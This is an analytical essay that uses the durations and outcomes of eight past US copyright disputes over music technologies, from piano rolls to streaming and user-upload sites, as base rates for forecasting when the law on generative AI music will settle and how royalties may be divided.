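# Base rates from past music industry disruptions for forecasting generative AI's economic effects

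## What are base rates, and how do music rights work?

Musicians and music companies have fought the makers of a series of new technologies over copying and payment since the player piano, a machine that played songs from perforated paper rolls. The latest fight is over software that turns a written request into a finished recording. By April 2026, copyright owners across the creative industries had filed more than 90 US lawsuits against AI companies, according to Rosenblatt and Singer's *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up With Technology?* (2026).

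Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know when the law on AI music will be resolved and who will collect the money after that. Legal resolution is the point after which courts and legislatures make no more significant changes to the law on a technology. An out-of-court settlement is a private agreement that ends a lawsuit. It may set a pattern for later business deals, but it sets no legal precedent, so even many settlements could leave the law as open as before.

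A forecaster could start with the details of the current lawsuits, or with how long earlier fights over music technology took and who ended up with the money. The earlier fights provide base rates. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Forecasting from those cases before looking at the details of the current one is called taking the outside view.

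### Forecasting from similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. He asked everyone to write down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at a similar stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. He could not name anything that made Kahneman's team better than the others. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

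The reference class here is the set of teams the expert could remember. Its base rates are a 40% failure rate and, for the teams that finished, a completion time of seven to ten years. The expert knew these figures when he shared the general optimism, but he hadn't thought of them as relevant. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers usually treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take an inside view, anchored on their own plans and scenarios, and their forecasts are too optimistic.

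The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure, reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on enough projects.
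3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Planners had estimated a cost of £320 million. Adjusting for past cost overruns on similar projects, without predicting what would go wrong on this one, raised the estimate to £400 million. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), that still left a 20% risk of overrun.

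Flyvbjerg also cites experimental support for the outside view. New college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, the average rating fell by 20%. Flyvbjerg is not a neutral judge of the method, since the UK transport department hired him to put it into practice. He does concede that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply to AI music.

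The usual objection to using base rates is that each forecaster can pick the reference class that suits them. In music, for example, Rosenblatt and Singer measured the time to legal resolution in the United States for six technologies and found that it ranged from 8 to 71 years, with a median of 17.5. The median falls to 12 if a forecaster counts only the three technologies that came with the internet (file sharing, on-demand streaming and sites for user uploads). Either choice is defensible. The problem is worse for AI in general. In *Multitudinous outside views*, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) remarks that a dozen AI researchers would offer at least a dozen reference classes.

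In an interview excerpted in the Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman deferred to Flyvbjerg on how to choose a reference class, but guessed that Flyvbjerg would say to pick more than one and compare them. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster has more thinking to do. Comparing classes helps less in a field with so few cases, because classes drawn from the same half-dozen disputes will overlap, which makes their agreement weak evidence.

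Some critics of the method propose a stricter test, under which the forecaster is drawing an analogy, and should call it one, if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. It is unclear whether AI music passes. The earlier technologies copied or transmitted existing songs, while generative AI makes new ones. But the six earlier cases also differ greatly from each other, which makes the test easier to pass and the resulting forecast less precise.

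### Two copyrights in every recording

Counting who won and who lost requires knowing who owns what. A recorded song contains two separate works. The composition is the music and lyrics, and the sound recording is one recorded performance of them. When a second band records the same song, there are two recordings of one composition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* explains that the two works usually have different owners, who license them separately.

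Songwriters commonly assign their compositions to a music publisher, which licenses them and passes on a share of the royalties. Performers commonly sign with a record label, which then controls the licensing of their recordings. So a dispute about "the music industry" usually has at least four parties on the rightsholders' side (songwriters, publishers, performers and labels), and a deal that satisfies the labels may do little for songwriters.

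Two rights matter most. The mechanical right is the right to reproduce a composition in copies such as piano rolls, records and downloads. The performance right is the right to play a work in public, including by broadcast or stream. In the United States, the performance right in a sound recording covers only digital transmissions, so AM and FM stations pay for the compositions they play but owe the labels and singers nothing for the recordings.

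Permission comes in several forms. A statutory licence, also called compulsory, is one that the law imposes: anyone may use the work on payment of a set rate, and the owner cannot refuse. A blanket licence covers a whole catalogue for one fee. Blanket licences usually come from a collecting society, a body that licenses many owners' rights together and distributes the royalties; ASCAP and BMI do this for performances of compositions in the United States. The types can overlap, so a licence may be both statutory and blanket. Everything else is direct negotiation, in which the owner can name a price or say no. The U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid* describes how these rules apply to the common uses:

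| Use in the US | Composition | Sound recording |
|---|---|---|
| AM/FM radio | Blanket licence from collecting societies | No licence needed |
| Online radio, where the listener doesn't choose the song | Blanket licence from collecting societies | Statutory licence |
| On-demand streaming | Blanket licence for the performance, statutory blanket licence for the mechanical right | Direct negotiation with the label |
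| Film, television, advertising | Direct negotiation | Direct negotiation |

A statutory licence can also set how royalties are divided. For online radio, the law gives 50% of the recording royalty to the copyright owner, often a label, and 45% to the featured artist. Backing musicians as a group get 2.5%, and so do backing vocalists. Performers paid through a label's negotiated deal have no guaranteed share and depend on their contracts.

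Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original, so nobody can be sure whether fair use covers a new technology until courts have ruled on it.

### Where the money from one stream goes

When a subscriber plays a song on a service such as Spotify, the service needs permission from the label to use the recording, from a collecting society to perform the composition, and from the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) to reproduce the composition. The MLC is a nonprofit that the government designated to run the statutory licence.

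DiMA, the streaming services' trade association, has estimated where $100 of subscription revenue goes. On its assumptions the division works out as follows:

| Recipient | Share of $100 |
|---|---|
| Streaming service | $26.30 |
| Record label | $43.28 |
| Performer | $12.31 |
| Producers and mixers | $2.34 |
| Musicians' and performers' unions | $0.67 |
| Songwriter | $10.99 |
| Music publisher | $3.66 |
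| Collecting society's fee | $0.45 |

DiMA is an interested party, and its payout estimate combines payments from 2021 with the composition rate for 2023, though Spotify similarly reports paying out close to 70% of its revenue. The split below the label level is much less certain. DiMA assumes that the performer's side gets 25% of recording revenue, but puts new artists as low as 15 to 20% and stars far higher. It also assumes that the songwriter has a favourable contract and keeps 75% of the composition money. Managers and lawyers may then take about a quarter of what the performer and the songwriter receive.

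The mechanical royalty for one song follows a public formula, which the MLC's *Explanation of Statutory Rates for Digital Audio Mechanical Uses* (2024) sets out:

$$\text{royalty per play} = \frac{\max(A, B) - C}{D}$$

For an ordinary paid subscription in 2026, the federal rules in the eCFR's *Royalty rates and calculations* set *A* at 15.3% of the service's revenue and *B* at 26.2% of what the service pays for recordings, with *B* capped at $1.10 per subscriber. *C* is the performance royalties the service already pays on the same songs, and *D* is the number of plays in the month, counting only those that reach 30 seconds.

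Suppose a service has a million subscribers at $10 a month and pays labels $5.86 million a month. Then *A* is $1.53 million. *B* would be about $1.54 million but is capped at $1.1 million, so *A* applies. If half of that goes to performance royalties, $765,000 remains, which is above the legal minimum of 60 cents per subscriber. Divided among a billion plays, that is $0.000765 per play. A song with 100,000 plays would earn $76.50 in mechanical royalties and about the same in performance royalties.

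The royalty pool here is a percentage of revenue, and extra listening does not enlarge it, so when one song gains plays the others lose money. The percentage is regularly disputed. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets it for five years at a time, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Royalty Board News, Issue 330* (2026) announced the start of the dispute over the 2028 to 2032 rate. The price can therefore keep changing even after legal questions are resolved.

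### What a generative music system does

A generative music system is an AI model that produces new audio from a text prompt, after training on existing recordings. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, describe two main designs. One converts recordings into sequences of coded units and learns to predict the next unit, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text. The other, diffusion, learns to turn random noise into music by removing the noise step by step. The products already have a sizeable market. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that Suno, a start-up that sells such a system, has reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue, and another from the streaming service Deezer that 44% of newly uploaded tracks are AI-generated. (That is a share of uploads, which may be very different from the share of listening.)

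Developers ordinarily copy recordings to train the model, and each recording contains a composition, so the copying involves the rights of two sets of owners. Neither of the US statutory licences described above covers training, so a developer needs either negotiated licences or a court to accept that the copying is fair use. Developers tend to stress that the model learns patterns and doesn't resell the recordings, while rightsholders tend to stress the effect on the market, because the output competes with the songs used in training.

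Payment is a separate difficulty. A streaming service records which songs it plays, but there is no comparable record of which training songs contributed to an AI-generated track, or how much. Zhang and colleagues tested methods for estimating this on an audio model and 22 catalogues of openly licensed music, and checked the estimates against what changed when they left a catalogue out. The estimates were so noisy that fixed fees worked better than royalties for nearly all the creators. If that holds for commercial systems, the per-play royalty is a poor template for AI licences, at least for now.

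### What to measure in the earlier disputes

For the question of when, the relevant measure is the number of years from a technology's arrival as a mass medium for music to legal resolution, with disputes that are still open counted as minimum durations. For the question of who collects, the relevant measures are whether a legislature imposed licences or the parties bargained for them, the industry's total revenue, how that revenue was divided among the parties in the table above, and what happened to musicians' work.

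The remaining measure is forecast error, the gap between what people predicted at the time and what followed. Flyvbjerg distinguishes two sources of error: optimism bias, in which forecasters honestly deceive themselves, and strategic misrepresentation, in which they deliberately shade a forecast to win approval or funding. He expects more misrepresentation where political and organisational pressure is high. Copyright disputes fit that description well, since many of the most prominent predictions come from companies that are suing, lobbying or raising money. A forecaster who takes those predictions at face value will reproduce any bias these motives introduced.

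## Which past disputes are comparable, and what happened in each?

The answers depend on which disputes a forecaster counts. A workable rule is to count a dispute if a new technology used music in a way that existing law or contracts did not cover, and an organised part of the industry fought it. Eight technologies qualify: the player piano, the phonograph, radio, home taping, sampling, file sharing, on-demand streaming and sites for user uploads.

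Six of the eight are on Rosenblatt and Singer's list. They study formats for distributing music to the public, so they treat piano rolls as background to the phonograph and leave out sampling, the practice of copying part of one recording into another.

Two of the eight, sampling and streaming, only just qualify. No trade association led a campaign against sampling. Individual copyright owners sued, often targeting the big labels that had released the records containing the samples. Sampling stays on the list because it is the only one of these technologies that turned old recordings into new ones, but a stricter forecaster could reasonably drop it. Only publishers and songwriters objected to streaming, because the labels had licensed the early services and part-owned some of them.

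### What the rule leaves out

The compact disc changed the industry as much as anything on the list, but it fails both conditions. Rosenblatt and Singer exclude it because the music business helped to design, launch and promote it. Philips and Sony developed the disc when Philips owned a major record group and Sony had a joint venture with CBS Records. CDs sold through the same shops as records and tapes and raised no significant new question of copyright law.

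Leaving out the CD has little effect on estimates of how long legal disputes take, because it caused none, but it distorts estimates of revenue more. According to Rosenblatt and Singer, the CD's peak in the late 1990s is the only time that US recorded-music revenue, adjusted for inflation, has exceeded its 1978 level. Companies tend to fight technologies that they expect to cost them money, so a reference class made up only of disputes will make new technology look worse for the industry than it has been on average. Such a class also can't show how often new technologies lead to disputes, though that matters less for AI music, which is already in dispute.

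Counting only mass media excludes technologies that failed, which creates a different bias. Sony introduced digital audio tape, which made perfect copies, in 1987. According to *The Past is Prologue* (Peters, 2025), labels and manufacturers agreed in 1989 to limit copying and to seek a royalty on the machines. The songwriter Sammy Cahn and several publishers, whom that agreement left out, sued Sony in 1990. The settlement led to a 1992 statute with a levy that also benefited songwriters and publishers, but the format never caught on with consumers. If the dispute contributed to that failure, a list of successful technologies understates the industry's power to stop a new technology.

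Sound film, which the musicians' union fought over jobs more than rights, is also off the list.

Peters uses a different reference class, made up of disputes over digital recording devices, internet radio, on-demand streaming and the iTunes store between 1990 and 2010. Legislation or an industry agreement at least partly settled each one, and he takes some comfort from that. He is general counsel of an independent record company, and his list omits the disputes that one side lost outright. A forecaster who relied on it would be more confident of compromise than the longer record justifies.

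### The eight cases

The years for six of the technologies come from Rosenblatt and Singer. The player piano's date is based on production figures from the 1908 lawsuit, and the date for sampling is approximate.

| Technology | Mass medium from | Who objected | What they contested | Legal outcome in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player piano | About 1902 | Publishers and composers | Whether a piano roll copies a song | Publishers lost in 1908, but Congress gave them a right to payment in 1909 |
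| Phonograph | 1901 | Publishers, later labels | Whether a record copies a song, and whether recordings deserve copyright | Congress covered songs in 1909 and recordings in 1971 |
| Radio | 1924 | Publishers, later labels and bandleaders | Whether stations must pay for songs and for records | Stations pay for songs (1925), but AM/FM stations owe nothing for recordings |
| Home taping | 1966 | Labels, with film studios in court | Private copying | Taping a broadcast to watch later is fair use (1984) |
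| Sampling | Late 1980s | Individual owners | Whether a short clip needs a licence | Appeals courts disagree |
| File sharing | 1999 | Labels, publishers and film studios | Liability for users' copying | File-sharing services lost (2001 to 2010), but an internet provider won (2026) |
| On-demand streaming | 2001 | Publishers and songwriters | Unpaid mechanical royalties | Congress created a blanket licence (2018) |
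| User uploads | 2005 | Viacom in court, labels in Congress | A site's liability for what users post | The safe harbour protected YouTube (2013) |

Owners of compositions gained a legal right to payment for piano rolls, records, radio and streaming. Owners of recordings did worse, with no federal copyright until 1971.

### Piano rolls, records and radio

By 1902 Americans were using at least 70,000 player pianos, and manufacturers made a million or more rolls that year without paying composers. The publisher White-Smith sued Apollo, a seller of the instruments and rolls, over two songs. The Supreme Court, in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), defined a copy of a composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Even the people who made the rolls could not read them as music, so the justices treated a roll as part of a machine and ruled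 for Apollo. They accepted that manufacturers might be using songs without paying but thought this was a matter for Congress. Justice Holmes agreed reluctantly because he thought the result protected less than copyright was meant to protect. About a year later Congress gave composers a right to payment for mechanical copies, subject to a statutory licence.

*From Player Piano to Generative AI* (Lind and Holz, 2026) argues that courts in this period misclassified rolls and records as mere machinery and so left recorded performances badly protected. This is a fair description of what happened to records, but it is a little harsh on the 1908 justices, who read the statute as every earlier court had.

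The phonograph raised the questions of whether a record copied the song and whether the recording itself deserved a copyright. An appeals court in Washington decided in 1901 that a wax cylinder did not copy the song, and Congress reversed that in 1909. The second question stayed open for decades while more than a dozen bills failed. Rosenblatt and Singer describe several objections to protecting recordings. Some opponents thought that recordings were not creative enough, or that protecting them was unconstitutional. Publishers and songwriters did not want to share royalties, and broadcasters and jukebox makers did not want to pay any. Even the musicians' union objected, partly because it feared that a fixed statutory royalty would weaken its members' bargaining power with the labels.

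Bootlegging ended the deadlock. In the late 1960s bootleggers began selling unauthorised albums of Bob Dylan and the Rolling Stones, and the labels wanted a single federal law against them instead of 50 state laws. The broadcasters softened their opposition because a right against copying would not oblige radio stations to pay for playing records. In 1971 Congress passed the Sound Recording Act, which created that right for new recordings only. The Act did not include a statutory licence, so a label could refuse permission to copy its recordings.

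Radio's first fight was over songs. The publisher Jerome H. Remick sued the owner of a Cincinnati station that had broadcast "Dreamy Melody" to promote its radio sets. A trial judge dismissed the case in 1924, and Radio Digest's *Court Gives Right to Use Music Free* reported the decision as a victory for broadcasters. Broadcasters also asked Congress for an exemption, but their bills never got out of committee, according to The Film Daily (1925). The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings bind only its own region, then reversed the dismissal in *Jerome H. Remick & Co. v. American Automobile Accessories Co.* (1925). It held that a broadcast could be a public performance even though each listener was at home, and that it could be for profit without an admission charge because the station was there to sell radios. Stations have needed licences for compositions ever since.

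RCA and the bandleader Paul Whiteman failed to stop a New York radio station from playing their records. In the 1930s RCA printed "Not Licensed for Radio Broadcast" on Whiteman's records, but the station bought and played them. RCA and Whiteman both won injunctions in *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (S.D.N.Y. 1939), a case in which the National Association of Performing Artists also took part. The Second Circuit threw out the injunctions in *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1940), reasoning that copyright is only a power to stop copying and that the station had copied nothing. It also held that a seller could not control what a buyer did with a record by printing a notice on it. Pennsylvania's highest court had decided the opposite in 1937, but the Second Circuit judges thought that any remedy should come from Congress.

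Congress created a performance right for recordings in 1995, but only for digital radio. Rosenblatt and Singer attribute AM and FM radio's continuing exemption to geography. Small and medium-sized companies own most stations and lobby members of Congress from all over the country, while the recording industry is concentrated in four states.

### Taping and sampling

The labels tried to stop cassette recorders in the late 1960s and failed. They became more worried around 1980, after revenue fell sharply and a government study found that 20% of Americans taped music at home. Bills introduced in 1982 would have legalised home taping in exchange for charges of up to 25% on recorders and a levy that would have raised the price of a good blank tape by about 30%. The electronics industry defeated the bills.

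Film studios led by Universal sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, and in the decisive ruling, in 1984, the Supreme Court held that taping a television broadcast at home to watch later was fair use. The ruling did not address copying a friend's album, an infringement that nobody could practically police. The labels mostly dropped the subject as buyers moved to CDs, which consumers could not record at first. British labels also lost in 1988, when the House of Lords ruled for Amstrad, which made a cheap machine that copied one cassette to another.

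In an early sampling case, *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991), a New York judge ruled against the rapper Biz Markie for using part of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)" without permission. The judge opened his opinion with the commandment against stealing and referred the matter to prosecutors. The ruling left open whether a tiny sample also needed a licence. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), a trial judge had thought a two-second guitar clip too small to matter, but the Sixth Circuit reversed him and announced a flat rule: "Get a license or do not sample."

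In *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* (2016), the Ninth Circuit refused to follow the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Bridgeport Music, Inc. v. Dimension Films* (2005). *Salsoul* concerned a 0.23-second horn note that Madonna's producer had allegedly taken for "Vogue", changing its pitch and adding effects. Copyright law ordinarily ignores trivial copying, and two of the three judges held that this exception covers recordings as well as compositions. They asked whether an average audience would recognise the source.

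The two courts disagreed about a provision of the statute that lets anyone imitate the sounds of a recording by performing them afresh. The Sixth Circuit inferred that any direct copying, however small, must infringe, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the inference. Kubik, then a law student, pointed out that the split puts Nashville and Los Angeles, two centres of American music, under different rules. The Supreme Court had still not resolved the split over sampling in 2026, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* (2026).

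### The internet disputes

Napster launched in June 1999 and let users copy songs from each other's computers, using a central server to index them. Record labels sued that December, and the service shut down in 2001 after the Ninth Circuit upheld the main findings against it. MP3.com, which let people play songs online from CDs they had proved they owned, lost a similar suit in 2000.

Later services dropped the central server so that they would know less about what their users were copying. This worked for a while, and in 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled for one of them, Grokster. Judge Sidney Thomas's opinion drew on past music technologies much as a forecaster would. In the passage that Peters quotes, he lists devices from the player piano to the MP3 player and observes that "time and market forces often provide equilibrium in balancing interests". A year later the Supreme Court reversed the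 ruling and held that a company is liable if it encourages its users to infringe. LimeWire, another such service, had to disable its software in 2010 and later agreed to pay the labels $105 million.

Rosenblatt and Singer treat the law on music files as settled from 2011, when a judge held that online storage of a user's own music qualified for the safe harbour. But the labels were still suing over file sharing, and had turned to internet providers. In 2019 a jury ordered the provider Cox to pay $1 billion because its subscribers had shared more than 10,000 works. An appeals court struck out the award but upheld part of the verdict (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). In March 2026 all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that Cox had neither induced the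 copying nor offered a service tailored to it. The ruling changed what copyright owners can demand of internet providers, so it is hard to call the law on file sharing settled in 2011.

The dispute over on-demand streaming was mostly about paperwork. The services had to obtain mechanical licences one song at a time, and the labels generally did not tell them who had written the songs. New releases grew from tens of thousands a year in the CD era to tens of thousands a day, and a lot of royalties went unpaid. A bill to create a blanket licence failed in 2006, when streaming earned too little to attract much interest. By the mid-2010s it earned a great deal, and publishers and songwriters sued Spotify and others. A settlement with Spotify in 2016 did not satisfy all of them. In 2018 Congress passed a new version of the blanket licence bill, which the publishers and the streaming services had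 drafted together.

YouTube opened to the public in 2005, and users filled it with clips they did not own. The major labels chose to bargain, and Warner signed first, in 2006, for a share of the advertising on videos that contained its music. Viacom, the owner of MTV, sued instead in 2007. The trial judge ruled for YouTube in 2010, the Second Circuit sent the case back in 2012, the judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the parties settled in 2014. Under the safe harbour, YouTube had to remove infringing videos when owners reported them, but it had no general duty to look for them. The labels complained that this let YouTube pay them much less than Spotify did, and Congress twice failed to pass bills that would have made sites do more. The European Union sided with the labels in 2019, when it adopted a directive that makes such sites responsible for licensing what their users upload.

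An early court victory is weak evidence of how a dispute will end. In the Remick, Whiteman, Bridgeport, Grokster and Cox cases, the side that won at first eventually lost, and Apollo's win over piano rolls was worth little after 1909. The usual rate of reversal is surely lower, since these disputes are well known partly because a higher court changed the result.

### Why the cases are not independent

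The eight disputes are a small sample of how the law absorbs a technology, and they are less useful because they are not independent. The rule from one dispute often became the starting point for the next. The 1908 justices relied on the earlier ruling about phonograph cylinders when they decided the piano-roll case. The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908) then described the piano-roll ruling as of great importance to record makers. Congress later dealt with both technologies in one statute. Its licence worked song by song, which suited piano rolls but became unmanageable for streaming a century later. The recording right of 1971 took the shape it did because radio stations were already playing records for free and wanted to continue.

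Some people and companies also appear in more than one dispute. In the 1908 Supreme Court case, Nathan Burkan represented the composer Victor Herbert, who supported the publisher. Burkan was also on the brief for the publisher Remick, an ASCAP member, in the 1925 radio case. The court in that case relied on an earlier suit by Herbert, which had established that a performance can be for profit without an admission charge. Michael Robertson founded both MP3.com and the company that won the 2011 ruling on online storage. Sony defended home taping in 1984 as a maker of recorders, and its music company was later the lead plaintiff against Cox. Napster and MP3.com both tried unsuccessfully to use Sony's 1984 victory in their defense.

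The end of one dispute can depend on the start of another. Rosenblatt and Singer observe that rightsholders often stop pressing for legal change when their revenue moves to a newer technology, as it did from cassettes to CDs and from downloads to streaming. They think the arrival of generative AI has more recently drawn the industry's attention away from user uploads.

Statisticians have a rough way to express the cost of this overlap. If every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ in the outcome of interest, then *n* cases carry about as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

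$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With eight cases, a correlation of 0.1 between them leaves the equivalent of 4.7 independent cases, and a correlation of 0.3 leaves 2.6. These figures are only illustrations because eight disputes are too few to measure the correlation, but it would be reckless to assume that it is zero. But the old disputes are also more similar to the fight over AI music than eight unrelated ones would be, because many of the same labels, publishers and statutes are involved.

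## How long did the law take to settle?

Rosenblatt and Singer measure from when a technology becomes a mass medium for music, which may be long after its invention, to the last significant court decision or statute. For example, Edison recorded sound in 1877, but they count records from 1901, when manufacturers could produce cylinders and discs in volume.

| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
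|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Volume manufacturing, 1901 | Sound Recording Act, 1971 | 70 |
| Radio | National networks, 1924 | Performance right for digital radio, 1995 | 71 |
| Home taping | Cassette recorder with built-in radio, 1966 | Betamax ruling, 1984 | 18 |
| Music files | Napster, 1999 | Ruling on online storage, 2011 | 12 |
| On-demand streaming | MusicNet, pressplay and Rhapsody, 2001 | Blanket licence statute, 2018 | 17 |
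| User uploads | YouTube, 2005 | Last ruling in Viacom's suit, 2013 | 8 |

The law took 32.7 years to settle on average, far above the median of 17.5, because records and radio each took about 70 years. For the four technologies that arrived after 1960, the mean is 13.75 years and the median 14.5. Rosenblatt and Singer conclude that the timelines have shrunk, though they warn against reading much into so few data points.

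These figures are for the United States. For many other countries, the figure for records would be 60 years, ending with a 1961 treaty that the United States never joined. For user uploads in the European Union, the figure is 14 years counting to the 2019 directive, or 19 counting to 2024, when the last member state had written the directive into national law.

### Why later disputes might be shorter

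Rosenblatt and Singer say there are a couple of explanations but give only one, that the industry tends to move on to newer technology. Spotify launched in the United States in 2011, while the labels were still fighting unauthorised downloads. By 2016 streaming revenue had grown more than fivefold and download revenue had fallen by almost half, so the labels no longer had much to gain from a better law on downloads.

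If this is right, the time to resolution partly measures the gap between one format and the next. CDs arrived in the United States 17 years after the cassette became a mass medium, and Napster arrived 16 years after CDs. Both gaps are close to the median time to resolution. It also means that a dispute can end while one side is still unhappy with the law. The dispute over user uploads is counted as resolved in 2013, but in 2020 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that the courts had tilted the balance towards online services and suggested that Congress consider tightening the rules. Congress has not tightened them.

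Rosenblatt and Singer only imply the other explanation, remarking that the pace of legal change has accelerated, that technology has made litigation more efficient, and that business deals can replace a legal answer. The lawsuits don't show much acceleration. The film studios' suit against Sony over the Betamax took eight years, from 1976 to 1984. Viacom sued YouTube in 2007 and was still losing in 2013. More than 50 labels sued Cox in 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026), and lost eight years later. The Supreme Court stage alone took 19 months, by SCOTUSblog's dates. Napster lost its appeal only 14 months after the labels sued, but earlier courts could also be quick, as the 1925 ruling on radio shows.

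Rosenblatt and Singer wrongly date the Betamax suit to 1978, which would make it two years shorter than it was. They also attribute the Napster appeal to the Second Circuit, although their footnote cites the Ninth. Neither error changes their table, where the period for home taping runs from 1966 to 1984 regardless of when the studios filed suit.

A third explanation, which seems at least as plausible, is that Congress had to decide whether recordings deserved copyright, who would own it, and which uses it would cover. In 1940 a congressional committee reported that "thought has not yet become crystallized on this subject". Once recordings had copyright, disputes were mostly about how to apply an existing right to a new machine or service.

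### Moving the end points

How long the law took to settle depends on which legal event a forecaster counts as the last. For radio, about a year after the clock starts, a court ruled that stations needed permission to broadcast songs. Congress gave recordings a performance right on digital radio after 71 years, but recordings made before 1972 were not covered until 2018, after 94 years. After 102 years, AM and FM stations still owe nothing for playing recordings, and a Senate subcommittee heard arguments about changing that in December 2025.

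Rosenblatt and Singer treat the law as settled in 1995 because a good portion of radio listening now happens over digital services, which do pay labels and performers. That is a reasonable argument about money, but it is weaker as evidence that the law had settled. Two surveys they cite put the online share of listening to AM and FM stations at 39% and 13%, so by either figure most of that listening earns labels and performers nothing. They also exclude failed bills as a rule, which lets them treat a law as settled while the losing side is still trying to change it.

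Rosenblatt and Singer treat a ruling about television as the end of the home taping dispute. Congress dealt with music in a 1992 statute that put a levy on digital recorders and barred lawsuits against consumers for noncommercial taping. Rosenblatt and Singer leave the statute out because it had virtually no effect on the industry. Including it would lengthen the dispute from 18 years to 26.

Their end point for music files, the 2011 ruling on online storage, is less secure. The safe harbour requires a service to have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers, and in 2016 the Second Circuit vacated the safe-harbour part of the ruling because the judge had defined repeat infringers too narrowly. Using 2016 as the end point would give 17 years instead of 12.

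The Supreme Court's ruling for Cox in March 2026 extends it to 27. Rosenblatt and Singer cite earlier rulings in the case but not this one. The appeals court had held that a company could be liable for supplying a service that it knew customers would use to infringe. The justices decided that knowledge is not enough. As Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, explains, the provider must intend the infringement, and there are only two ways to show that:

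1. The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
2. It tailored the service to infringement, which is not the case if the service has substantial lawful uses.

Two of the nine justices agreed with the result but would have left open liability for aiding and abetting. Mann expects the opinion to be the standard statement of the rules for a while, and can imagine it coming up in disputes about AI systems that misbehave in ways nobody intended.

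The billion-dollar verdict against Cox very likely affected the law on file sharing, even though Cox sold internet access and the law on file-sharing services themselves had arguably been clear since Grokster lost in 2005. The labels were suing over the same conduct as before, customers' unauthorised copying of songs. The appeals courts had also "split three ways" over what the Grokster ruling meant for online services, according to the question that the Supreme Court agreed to decide.

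The Cox ruling may not have settled the law. Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reports that the labels dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice within weeks of the ruling, but that their 2019 suit against the provider RCN was still open. RCN's sister company, Grande Communications, was still asking an appeals court for judgment in July, in its *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision in Cox Communications* (2026). Congress could also change the rules. Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* describes bills in both chambers that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) reports that members of both parties at a June hearing wanted to update copyright law to address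 online piracy.

Starting dates are also a matter of judgement. The streaming services of 2001 attracted few subscribers, and streaming earned a single-digit share of industry revenue until the early 2010s. Counting from Spotify's US launch in 2011, the law on streaming would have taken 7 years to settle instead of 17. Radio stations mostly broadcast live music in the 1920s, and the first regular disc-jockey programme began in 1935. Counting from 1935, the dispute over recordings on the radio took 60 years to reach the 1995 statute.

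### Cases that have not ended

A stricter count would use the latest significant legal event for each technology and leave a dispute open where the law is still in doubt. It would also include the player piano and sampling, which Rosenblatt and Singer did not measure:

| Technology | Latest position in the US | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Player piano | Statutory licence, 1909 | 7 |
| User uploads | Last ruling in Viacom's suit, 2013 | 8 |
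| On-demand streaming | Blanket licence statute, 2018 | 17 |
| Home taping | Ban on suits against home tapers, 1992 | 26 |
| Music files | Cox ruling, 2026, with further changes possible | At least 27 |
| Sampling | Appeals courts still disagree | Over 35 |
| Records | Sound Recording Act, 1971 | 70 |
| Radio | AM and FM stations still exempt | At least 102 |

Three of the eight disputes are censored, meaning that they have not yet ended and only their minimum durations are known. Calculating a mean would require guessing when they will end, but the median is easier to find. Four of the eight disputes ended within 26 years, and the other four have all lasted longer. Dropping the three unresolved disputes would give a median of 17 years, which is too short because most of those disputes are long.

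Even this count may make the law look quicker to settle than it was. The safe harbour only matters to a company that would be liable without it, so the Cox ruling arguably changes the position of sites like YouTube as well. If so, the dispute over user uploads has lasted 21 years instead of 8.

The two added cases also weaken the idea that the law is speeding up. Congress settled the player-piano dispute in seven years at the start of the twentieth century, while the courts have left sampling unresolved since the 1980s. Adding 7 years and "over 35" to the six original figures leaves the median at 17.5 years.

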